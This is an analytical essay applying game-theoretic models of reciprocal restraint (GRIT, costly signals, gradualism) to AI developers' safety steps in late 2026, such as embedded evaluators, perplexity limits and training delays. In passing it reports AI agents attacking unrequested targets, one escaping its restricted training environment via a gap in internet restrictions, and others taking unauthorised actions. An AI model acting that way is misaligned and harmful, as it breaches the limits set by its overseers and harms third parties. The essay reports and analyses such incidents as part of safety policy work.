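That reassurance depends on all cycles mattering about equally. If the tenth counts more than four and a half times as much as each of the others, the initiator ends up worse off than if it had never started. Under recursive self-improvement, one cycle might well count that much, and a clever exploiter would wait until that cycle to betray the initiator.

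### How costly must a step be?

An exploiter copies steps that require little sacrifice. To tell an exploiter from a fearful rival, a developer needs a costly signal, an act that a party with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a theory of reassurance on such signals and applied it to Gorbachev. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

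*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) models this as a two-round game. In each round, two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, each knowing its own type but not the other's. A trustworthy player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other. An untrustworthy player gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Either type gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. The first round has the same payoffs on a different scale, and the question is how large its stakes should be compared with the second round's.

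Suppose two players each see a 20 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy. Each expects a trustworthy player to cooperate in the first round and an untrustworthy one to defect. Each will cooperate in the second round only if the other cooperated in the first. Their expected scores over both rounds are as follows.

| First-round stakes, as a share of the second round's | Trustworthy player cooperates first | Trustworthy player holds back | Untrustworthy player cooperates first | Untrustworthy player defects at once |
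|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

With stakes at 10 per cent, trustworthy and untrustworthy players both do better by cooperating first, so a friendly move doesn't show which type a player is. At 50 per cent, the trustworthy player cooperates but the untrustworthy one prefers to take what it can immediately, so cooperation shows that a player is trustworthy. At 100 per cent, even a trustworthy player finds cooperation too dangerous.

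With trust at p, the stakes have to lie between 2p and 2p/(1 − 2p) for this to work. At 20 per cent trust, that means between 40 and 67 per cent of the later stakes. At 10 per cent, it means between 20 and 25 per cent. Less trust calls for smaller first steps, as Kydd found, but it also leaves much less room for error. (If trust starts above one half, trustworthy players will take their chance in the second round anyway, so exploiters can hide among them when the first stakes are low.)

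To persuade the rival, a step must be large enough that an exploiter wouldn't copy it, which conflicts with keeping it small. In the developers' example, a step of one tenth was small enough to risk at 10 per cent trust. In Kydd's game, a step of one tenth is also small enough for an exploiter to copy. The payoffs in the two examples differ, but the conflict doesn't depend on the exact numbers. When the initiator gives up almost nothing, the step is safe, but the rival learns almost nothing about the initiator from it.

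Sceptical international relations scholars, known as "offensive realists", argue that a signal is nearly always either too dangerous for a frightened state to send or so safe that a hostile state will send it too. They call this a Goldilocks problem. Kydd replies that both kinds of state lose equally when somebody exploits them, but only the hostile state gives up a gain by cooperating. There should therefore always be some level of risk that a frightened state will accept and a hostile one won't. When Yoder and Haynes tested the game in a laboratory, medium stakes worked best, though players cooperated less than the model predicts, particularly when trust began low.

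Kydd's answer is right for those payoffs, but it depends on his central condition, which can fail. In the developers' example, an exploiter gains 4 points by taking advantage of a rival that has fully restored its safeguards, while a trustworthy developer gains only 2 from mutual restraint. Because the exploiter stands to gain more, it may accept a bigger risk. If two developers play the two-round game with these scores and trust is below one third, no first stake completely separates exploiters from trustworthy developers. A market that gives most of the profit to one winner would have payoffs like these.

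An initiator may therefore do better by choosing a different kind of step, one that sets back an aggressor more than a peaceful state because it takes away the means of aggression. Yoder and Haynes mention reducing forces, investing in weapons that are useful mainly for defence, and joining institutions that limit what a state can do. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tank divisions was such a step, but Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was not, since he hardly wanted them. Delaying a release by a month sets back an honest AI developer about as much as a dishonest one. Letting outsiders see its training plans would be a greater sacrifice for a developer that intended to race ahead in secret.

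A message commits its sender to even less than a small step does, but it can sometimes be informative. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström distinguish very tough, fairly tough and normal types. The very tough and normal types both mainly want the opponent not to arm, which gives them a reason to sound conciliatory. The fairly tough type wants to do whatever the opponent does, and values knowing what that will be more than the others do. A message can therefore reveal something about the fairly tough type while leaving the very tough type, the most dangerous, indistinguishable from the normal type.

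A more recent model, *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), considers when a well-meaning party should make a sacrifice to reassure a rival. When the sacrifice is moderate, such parties sometimes make it, but only after private warnings of trouble. Ill-meaning parties imitate them just often enough that the receiver is barely willing to believe the signal. If there is even a small chance that the exchange will leak, it becomes part of a public reputation, which can lead to lasting peace or lasting conflict. An initiator that announces everything, as Osgood wanted, could struggle to repair its reputation after an early failure.

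### What repeated play has to add

If both developers have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, there is no innocent rival to discover. Suppose one restores a share s of its safeguard. The other gets 2 + 2s if it matches and 2 + 4s if it doesn't, so in a single cycle it never matches, however small the step. This makes p zero, which is below even the 1/11 threshold.

The 2006 review of Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, lists the usual ways out of this problem as making cooperation conditional, setting up institutions, or relying on a dominant power to lead. An initiator can do only the first alone, and it has to show that refusing now will leave the rival worse off later.

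How much "later" counts depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight a developer gives to the next cycle compared with this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the race will continue on similar terms. Suppose the initiator will keep its share restored for as long as the rival matches it, and will drop it for good otherwise. Matching gives the rival 2s more than the starting level in every cycle, worth 2s/(1 − δ) in total. Refusing gives it 4s once. It matches if

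2s/(1 − δ) > 4s, so δ must exceed 1/2.

A smaller step reduces the initiator's risk, but it doesn't make an exploiter any more willing to accept restraint, because the step size s cancels out.

The prospect of bigger steps changes the rival's behaviour for a while. Suppose the initiator restores a tenth and promises to restore everything in the next cycle if the rival matches it. A rival that matches the tenth and then betrays the initiator gets 0.2 now and 4 in the next cycle. It prefers this to the 0.4 it would get by betraying the initiator immediately if 0.2 + 4δ > 0.4, which holds for any δ above 1/20. Almost any exploiter would therefore match the first step, so doing so would reveal very little about how the rival will act when the stakes are high.

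Mutual restraint therefore lasts only if developers care enough about later cycles and the initiator is willing to withdraw its own restraint when a rival cheats. That willingness is hard to reconcile with Osgood's rule of persistence.

The initiator also has to notice the cheating. If a rival can cheat for m cycles before the initiator finds out, the rival does better by being honest only if δ^m is above 1/2. With δ at 0.9, that holds for up to six cycles. If a release cycle lasts three months, the rival gains from a breach that stays hidden for seven cycles, or 21 months. A rival could hardly hide shorter testing for that long, but it might well hide weak security.

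A known end date undermines cooperation more than slow discovery of cheating does. An exploiter that expects a last cycle will cheat in it. If both sides are exploiters and both know when the last cycle is, neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier cycle. Cooperation is easier to sustain in the AI race because nobody knows when the race will end, or whether it will. But a developer that believes the next model could settle the race has a very low δ, whatever it says about the long term.

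### How fast should the steps grow?

Joel Watson studied partners who don't know whether they can trust each other and who decide together how much to put at stake. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) selects an equilibrium in which they start small. Its companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, found that in the best equilibria the stakes generally grow over time, it quickly becomes clear which partners are good, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. These results are strong theoretical support for Osgood's third rule, though in GRIT the initiator sets the stakes alone and can't count on the rival to agree to a schedule.

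The pace matters because an exploiter has to decide when to betray the initiator. In the developers' example, betrayal at share s gains 4s immediately. Waiting one cycle gains 2s now and four times the next share later, discounted by δ. For an exploiter with a δ of 0.4, waiting is worthwhile only if the next share is at least a quarter larger than the present one.

If developers restore safeguards in equal steps of a tenth, the restored share first doubles, from 10 to 20 per cent, so this exploiter waits. It betrays the initiator at around 40 to 50 per cent, when the next step increases the share by only a quarter. If each share were only a fifth larger than the last, the exploiter would betray at the first step, when the initiator has only 0.2 to lose. But starting from a tenth, the developers would then need thirteen more cycles to reach full restoration, which could take several years.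 Faster growth brings the benefits sooner but encourages exploiters to wait for a larger gain.

Slow growth doesn't expose a patient exploiter, because a rival with δ above 1/2 cooperates for as long as it expects the race to continue. A rival that copies nine steps and cheats at the tenth either has a δ in the narrow band between 0.45 and 0.5, or is patient and thinks the race will end soon. The second kind is more worrying in AI because it would have an excellent record until it changed its mind about when the race would end.

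### Steps that nobody can take back

Some steps are hard to reverse. A developer that publishes the design of a new monitoring system can't make its rivals forget it, and a long contract with an outside tester may be expensive to break. If neither side can reverse its steps, the betrayal at the tenth step becomes impossible. The worst a rival can do is stop, which leaves the initiator 0.2 worse off.

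This protection also limits how far the two sides can cooperate. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, modelled two players with prisoner's dilemma incentives who can raise their level of cooperation or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Each can punish the other only by refusing to give more, so each cooperates today for the sake of increases tomorrow. They can't move to full cooperation at once, because there would be no further increases to lose. For the same reason, neither would take the final step, so they never quite reach full cooperation.

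In Kydd's and Watson's models, players start small because they don't know each other's intentions. Lockwood and Thomas show that two sides would have to move gradually even if they knew each other's intentions perfectly.

With the linear payoffs of the developers' example, cooperation can get arbitrarily close to full if δ exceeds the payoff a player loses by its own step divided by the payoff it gains from the other's. Restoring the safeguard lowers a developer's payoff by 2, and the rival's restoration raises it by 4, so the threshold is again 1/2. The largest steps that the players can sustain shrink over time. With δ at 0.9, both restore 44 per cent in the first cycle and reach 69, 83 and 90 per cent in the next three. With δ at 0.6, they restore only 17 per cent in the first cycle and reach just over half after four. At 1/2 or below, neither restores anything, even if the steps are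 tiny.

These steps get smaller as cooperation proceeds, whereas Osgood wanted them to get larger. The right order depends on the reason for going slowly. An initiator that is learning whether to trust its rival should start small and take larger steps as evidence arrives. Two exploiters with nothing to learn about each other can restore many safeguards immediately, as long as enough are left to restore that both have a reason to continue. A developer that doesn't know which situation it is in risks more by starting too large than too small, so Osgood's order is safer.

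Straight-line payoffs are also unusually favourable. More often, the first week of restored testing catches the worst problems, while the eighth catches few and may cost the most in lost sales. Lockwood and Thomas found that when payoffs curve smoothly like this, cooperation levels off short of the ideal, however patient the players are. Near the ideal, both players gain very little from a further joint increase, but each still saves a noticeable amount by skipping its own share. In one of their examples, where full cooperation is 1 and δ is 0.8, the players start at 0.4 and approach 0.8 but never pass it. Greater patience raises this limit, and the shortfall becomes trivial as δ approaches 1.

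Small steps work less well for safeguards that are worth little until complete. Weight security is one such safeguard if it does little good until the last gap is closed. In an example where the benefit jumps at completion, the players never complete the safeguard, no matter how patient they are. Developers would be wise to leave such safeguards out of a gradual sequence and agree on them all at once, or wait for a regulator to require them.

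A little reversibility helps. Lockwood and Thomas report that letting players reduce their cooperation by a small percentage makes cheating somewhat more tempting, but this is outweighed by the harsher punishment it allows. In the linear case, this is true for any degree of reversibility. The result gives another reason besides caution to prefer reversible steps, as Matthew Bunn does, because an initiator that can take back part of its concession has more influence over the rival's next move. But the initiator also has more to lose if the rival takes back everything at once, so the best steps for a wary initiator are probably ones that either side can undo, but only slowly.

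The trade economist Chisik (1998) describes another kind of commitment. As two countries lower tariffs, their firms specialise and build capacity for each other's markets. Returning to high tariffs would waste both countries' investment, so each stage makes the next one easier to sustain. Cooperation therefore starts slowly and deepens, as Osgood hoped. Delays and extra tests don't create this growing commitment by themselves. They might if developers came to depend on shared test results or common security tools that a company would lose if it stopped cooperating.

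## Have AI developers already taken steps of this kind?

To some extent they have. Between September and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each took public steps that made them easier to check or slowed them down, and urged the rest of the industry to join in. OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's first step. When Anthropic took its most burdensome step, delaying its next model, OpenAI responded with a statement of principles that did not slow OpenAI down. Neither company appears to have had Osgood in mind, so comparing the exchange with GRIT is an interpretation.

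### Outsiders inside the company

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and that in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

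He proposed a three-part plan. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its staff, systems and records. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, and called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same.

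Admitting evaluators was a sensible first step. It need not delay a model, and it makes later promises easier to check, which is why Amodei called it the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Osgood had expected rivals to accept inspection only as their suspicions faded, but Anthropic offered it at the outset.

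By the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had both supported Amodei, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators of its own.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. If it does, METR can describe the kind of information removed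 and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who see less but can also publish freely. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A promise to "admit evaluators" could therefore mean very different things, and a rival that wanted to look cooperative could make the same promise but give evaluators less access.

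Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners and have decades of experience with them. He is probably right about a full audit, but for GRIT they would only need to confirm that a developer carried out a particular step, which is easier. For example, one person with the right access can see whether a training run began in January or December.

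Evaluators' limited access may be the bigger problem. The blogger Zvi called the commitment excellent but wrote after 30 November that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thinks the companies are giving evaluators some access, but less than an employee would have, to protect their intellectual property.

He made this complaint about OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In mid-October, UA.News described METR's terms at Anthropic in detail but OpenAI's version only as a promise. OpenAI will have reciprocated this step mainly in words until its evaluators work under comparable terms.

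### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives some idea of what outsiders can learn. METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and surveys of how much employees thought AI helped them. It also conducted about 15 interviews with important staff.

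METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. In passages quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration. It also saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but it was less sure of this, having changed its mind several times as more information came in.

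Readers cannot check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made the report harder to check. In a reply reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks.

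That argument is reasonable, and it applies to almost any evidence about pace. The facts that would best prove a developer has slowed down would often help a rival speed up. An embedded evaluator is supposed to solve this by seeing the evidence and publishing only the conclusion, but then everyone else has to trust the evaluator. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but companies give it access to their models, including free use for its own research.

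The redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its September pledge. McCandlish said this assessment began earlier and was separate from the embedded team, and its terms were much looser. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, whereas under the October terms it can remove only particular kinds of information. The embedded team's first report will show how much difference this makes in practice.

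METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version METR read, Anthropic thought it plausible that the overall factor did exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk.

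A rival could take this as a reason to discount Anthropic's announcements. But Anthropic also gave METR both versions and let it publish the criticism, which a developer mainly trying to deceive people would be unlikely to do. Either way, the episode shows why a developer's own account of its pace isn't enough for others to act on.

### A number for the pace of progress

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He asked other developers to adopt it and to agree on limits that none would cross until they could monitor their models better.

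A language model predicts one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose it gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, up to p_N. Its log-perplexity is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A lower score means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At 0.8 it is choosing among 2.2.

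These small differences in score seem to matter a lot. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it considers transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is a good reason to set a limit in advance, because a developer that waits to see the new abilities will already have built the model.

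The measure is much less useful for comparing developers. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, so that the logarithms add up to −200 for both. If one developer's software divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the first developer reports a log-perplexity of 0.8 and the second reports 1.0, although the models predict the passage equally well.

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct this, but the results also depend on which text is used. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. A fair comparison would need an independent body to test every developer's model on the same unpublished text.

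Perplexity also does not capture improvements made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Zvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to models that reason step by step. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed almost all of that progress. Pachocki wisely proposed using perplexity together with other measurements, but developers would have to agree on those as well.

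He admitted that publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but said that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage. He linked to Amodei's September essay at that point. The link is the best evidence that one company was responding to the other, although it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have kept the scores secret without the essay.

The publication made OpenAI more transparent but did not restrain it. Like the superpowers with their bombers and missiles, AI developers will have trouble negotiating limits unless they agree on a measure of pace. OpenAI has proposed one, but according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki did not settle which safety milestone would let developers pass the first limit, or who would check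 that they had reached it.

Early responses to OpenAI's perplexity score included both objections and praise. Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different developers' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI's example. Zvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores, even if people could at first use them only to compare models from the same company. He noted that Anthropic had said it preferred to measure what models can do but had not named a specific alternative.

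### The announcements of 30 November

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but on November 30 Amodei announced that it would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It has also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

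The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had been making models more capable moved to safety, security and compliance work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Moving people makes the delay more convincing, because it would be awkward to move them all back as soon as a rival pulled ahead. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay.

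If METR is right about the doubling, Anthropic gives up about twelve weeks of progress at the old rate in six weeks, minus whatever its smaller-scale research recovers. This is a real sacrifice, but the same doubling gave Anthropic about a year of extra progress over the previous year, so a rival might think the leader is just taking a rest.

Anthropic's other new measure slows recursive self-improvement directly. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

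Waiting sets researchers back less than it seems to, because they can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model lets them work 20 per cent faster. The table shows what they lose by waiting, in days of work with the previous model.

| Length of the wait | New model makes research 20% faster | New model doubles the speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 12 days | 60 days |
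| 90 days | 18 days | 90 days |

At present, the 14-day wait probably delays each Anthropic model by a few days. It would set Anthropic back much more if models began to improve in large jumps, which is also when a wait would be most useful. Anthropic might be tempted to drop the rule at that point.

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It opens with the view that AI should empower people and leave them in control. Altman and Brockman give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people. They propose that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new level of capability.

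This may not have been a reply. The timing suggests that it was, and Webtekno's headline presented it as support for Anthropic. But 30 November was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, and The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* connects the statement to that date and to themes that Altman had been raising since September. Pachocki had made much the same proposal eight days earlier. The statement also leaves out government intervention, which would be strange in a reply because it was the main subject of Amodei's essay. OpenAI had most likely already planned to publish something that day, although Amodei's announcement may have influenced the hour or the wording.

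The statement hardly restrained OpenAI. The company promised to keep publishing its perplexity scores, which has some value. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the statement, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

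Downes's criticism is a little unfair, because a limit that developers can loosen as their safeguards improve would still restrict them until then. Osgood's steps were adjustable too. But until someone sets the first numerical limit, OpenAI can train whatever it would have trained anyway.

### Pauses that followed accidents

Altman and Brockman offered some evidence of sacrifice, writing that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The pause may well have hurt OpenAI competitively, but it differed from Anthropic's delay because OpenAI stopped after one of its agents had escaped its restricted training environment. According to Webtekno, the agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot service, and OpenAI's agents had also accessed government websites without permission.

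Anthropic has paused after accidents as well. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one where its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

A developer whose agents have broken into other people's computers has to find out why, whatever its rivals are doing. Pausing to do so shows that it is responsible enough to fix a serious fault, but shows much less about whether it would hold back for the sake of mutual restraint. Rivals also have little reason to match such a pause if they believe their own systems are sound.

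The distinction isn't sharp. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and Anthropic's November delay follows that advice. Accidents may have motivated voluntary steps, as the Cuban missile crisis did for Kennedy and Khrushchev. But if no incident prompted the delay itself, as Amodei says, Anthropic chose it freely, which makes it better evidence of the company's intentions than a forced delay would be.

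### Google, Meta and xAI

The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Google DeepMind and xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, supported Amodei's call in September. Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

All five frontier developers have therefore promised some form of outside scrutiny. They could keep this promise with an independent auditor who visits once a year and reads only what the company chooses to provide. The accord also doesn't commit them to developing or releasing models more slowly.

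Anthropic's delay gives Google, Meta and xAI six weeks to catch up or pull ahead, whatever OpenAI does. If even one of them takes the opportunity, Anthropic will find it harder to justify a second delay to its new shareholders.

### How well do the steps fit Osgood's rules?

| Step | Announced in advance? | Invited an answer? | Can rivals check it? | Costly? | Answer by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
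| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, 12 September | Yes, a month before they started | Yes, mostly through governments | Yes, METR can confirm its access | Moderately: it exposes secrets and embarrassing findings | OpenAI promised to match it, and the industry accord includes a looser pledge |
| OpenAI's perplexity scores, 22 November | No, it published them with the proposal | Yes, directly | Not from outside | Moderately: rivals learn where OpenAI stands | Some praise and some technical objections |
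| Anthropic's six-week delay, 30 November | Partly, since the planned start had already passed | Indirectly, through proposed laws | Evaluators inside can | Yes, though other research continues | OpenAI's statement hours later, which may not have been a reply |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 30 November | Yes | Indirectly, through proposed laws | Only from inside | Slightly, at present | The same statement, which includes no waiting period |
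| OpenAI's statement, 30 November | It promised further perplexity scores | Yes, addressed to every frontier developer | Only the promised scores | Hardly | Too early to tell |

Anthropic's September pledge fits Osgood's rules best, because the company announced it as part of a wider plan, did not wait for anyone to agree, and carried it out about a month later. OpenAI's promise to match it is the clearest response in the exchange.

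The later steps fit GRIT less well. Anthropic's November delay was a larger step than admitting evaluators, and it followed OpenAI's promise and its publication of the perplexity scores. But Amodei explained the delay by the speed of AI progress and didn't present it as a reward for anything OpenAI had done. OpenAI therefore couldn't know whether a better response in October would have earned a bigger step in November, or whether matching the delay now would lead to another. Anthropic has not offered the prospect of larger steps, which is one of the few things that makes even a selfish rival want to reciprocate.

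The invitations were also indirect. Gorbachev asked the United States to respond to his halt on anti-satellite tests, while Amodei addressed Congress more than he did Altman. He proposed five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier as a whole. He presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a way to show that the company believed in these principles. Competition law may partly explain why the invitations were indirect. But a rival that expects a law to bind everyone soon has a reason to wait, since acting early would slow it down and bring it little benefit.

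OpenAI asked rivals to respond by publishing the same measurement, on which its own position was already known. Osgood would have advised it to welcome a different disclosure of similar value, such as Anthropic's scores on capability tests. Otherwise, each company might wait for the other to accept its preferred measure.

Each company's concessions so far have suited its own position. Anthropic gave up time when, by METR's estimate, it was moving faster than ever. OpenAI shared information when it had mathematics results that it was happy for people to notice. These steps may still be sincere, but like Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, they are weak evidence of the initiator's intentions because they suit the initiator.

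### Marketing, regulation and the 14 days

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in the largest public offering in history, and announced the delay eleven days later. One can easily read Amodei's essay as advertising for a company whose brand is caution. The shares rose by about 8 to 10 per cent that day, but they were recovering from a fall the week before, and reports of a forthcoming Anthropic announcement on encryption appeared at the same time, so we can infer little from the price about what investors thought of the delay.

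The timing is also odd for a sales pitch, because the company had already sold the shares, and new shareholders don't usually welcome a delay to the next product. The September pledge and METR's arrival fit the marketing explanation better because they came before the listing. But METR's report also came out two weeks before the listing, with an unflattering comparison between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately.

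Anthropic's behaviour in the autumn gives more serious grounds for doubt. According to The Indian Express, it completed training runs for unreleased models in July, in August and September, and in September and October. The last one finished around or after the time Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He had said that pacing didn't mean halting training, so this was consistent with his essay. A sceptical rival would still notice that Anthropic asked for restraint in September but waited until November to delay a large training run.

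Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that has just raised $81.3 billion can afford licensed audits and long risk reports far more easily than a start-up can. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten American restrictions on exports of chips and related technology. These would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

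Other parts of his proposal fit this explanation less well. In passages Zvi quotes, Amodei argued that states should be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and that a company should remain liable for the harm it causes even if it has complied with every rule. A company that wanted protection from regulators and courts would be more likely to ask for the opposite. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which applies to Anthropic's own voluntary steps too.

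The third criticism is that Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has imposed only 14 days on itself. If safety requires the longer wait, 14 days looks inadequate. Amodei replied that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

Under GRIT, this is the least troubling of the criticisms, because a first step should be small. Fourteen days is about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic would have a stronger defence if it had said what would lead it to lengthen its own wait. For example, it could have offered to move to 21 days once one other frontier developer adopted a wait of any length. Without such an offer, rivals have no assurance that Anthropic will do more if they adopt a 14-day wait, and they can't tell what they forgo by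 doing nothing.

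## What sequence of steps could AI developers use?

Anthropic didn't say in November what it would do if a rival matched its 14-day wait. A developer that followed Osgood would announce, before taking its first step, what it would do if a rival reciprocated. It would also decide how large a loss it could accept if none did.

### Osgood's rules in a company

Osgood thought a country could take risks as long as it kept the capacity to retaliate. The nearest equivalent for a developer is the ability to resume training quickly. That requires computing power it hasn't committed to a year-long lease, engineers who can return from safety work, and a training run with its data prepared and code tested. If a rival then pulls ahead, the developer loses only the days it chose to wait, not another month of preparation. Its chips can serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime. Nolan reported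 that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some advanced training in 2026, so a large developer can evidently stop for a few weeks and carry on.

Osgood also wanted a country to keep enough conventional force to meet a conventional attack. For a developer, that means having products to sell while it holds back the next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, criticizes the company for releasing Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models ten days before it listed its shares. Apart from the general release of some newer models, the only thing delayed was a training run that no outsider could see. By Osgood's standards, Anthropic was right to keep selling, because a developer with a good income can hold back for longer. But it is fair to complain that nobody could see the training delay.

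Sincerity is hard for a company. A developer would have to restrain executives who like to boast about being ahead, much as Osgood wanted governments to restrain belligerent generals. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa dismissed Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global mechanism to slow AI down, because Amodei's blog posts had made him think that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic had said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. GRIT doesn't need the other developers to take part at the start, because one developer acts alone, but it would soon need credible evidence that developers had slowed.

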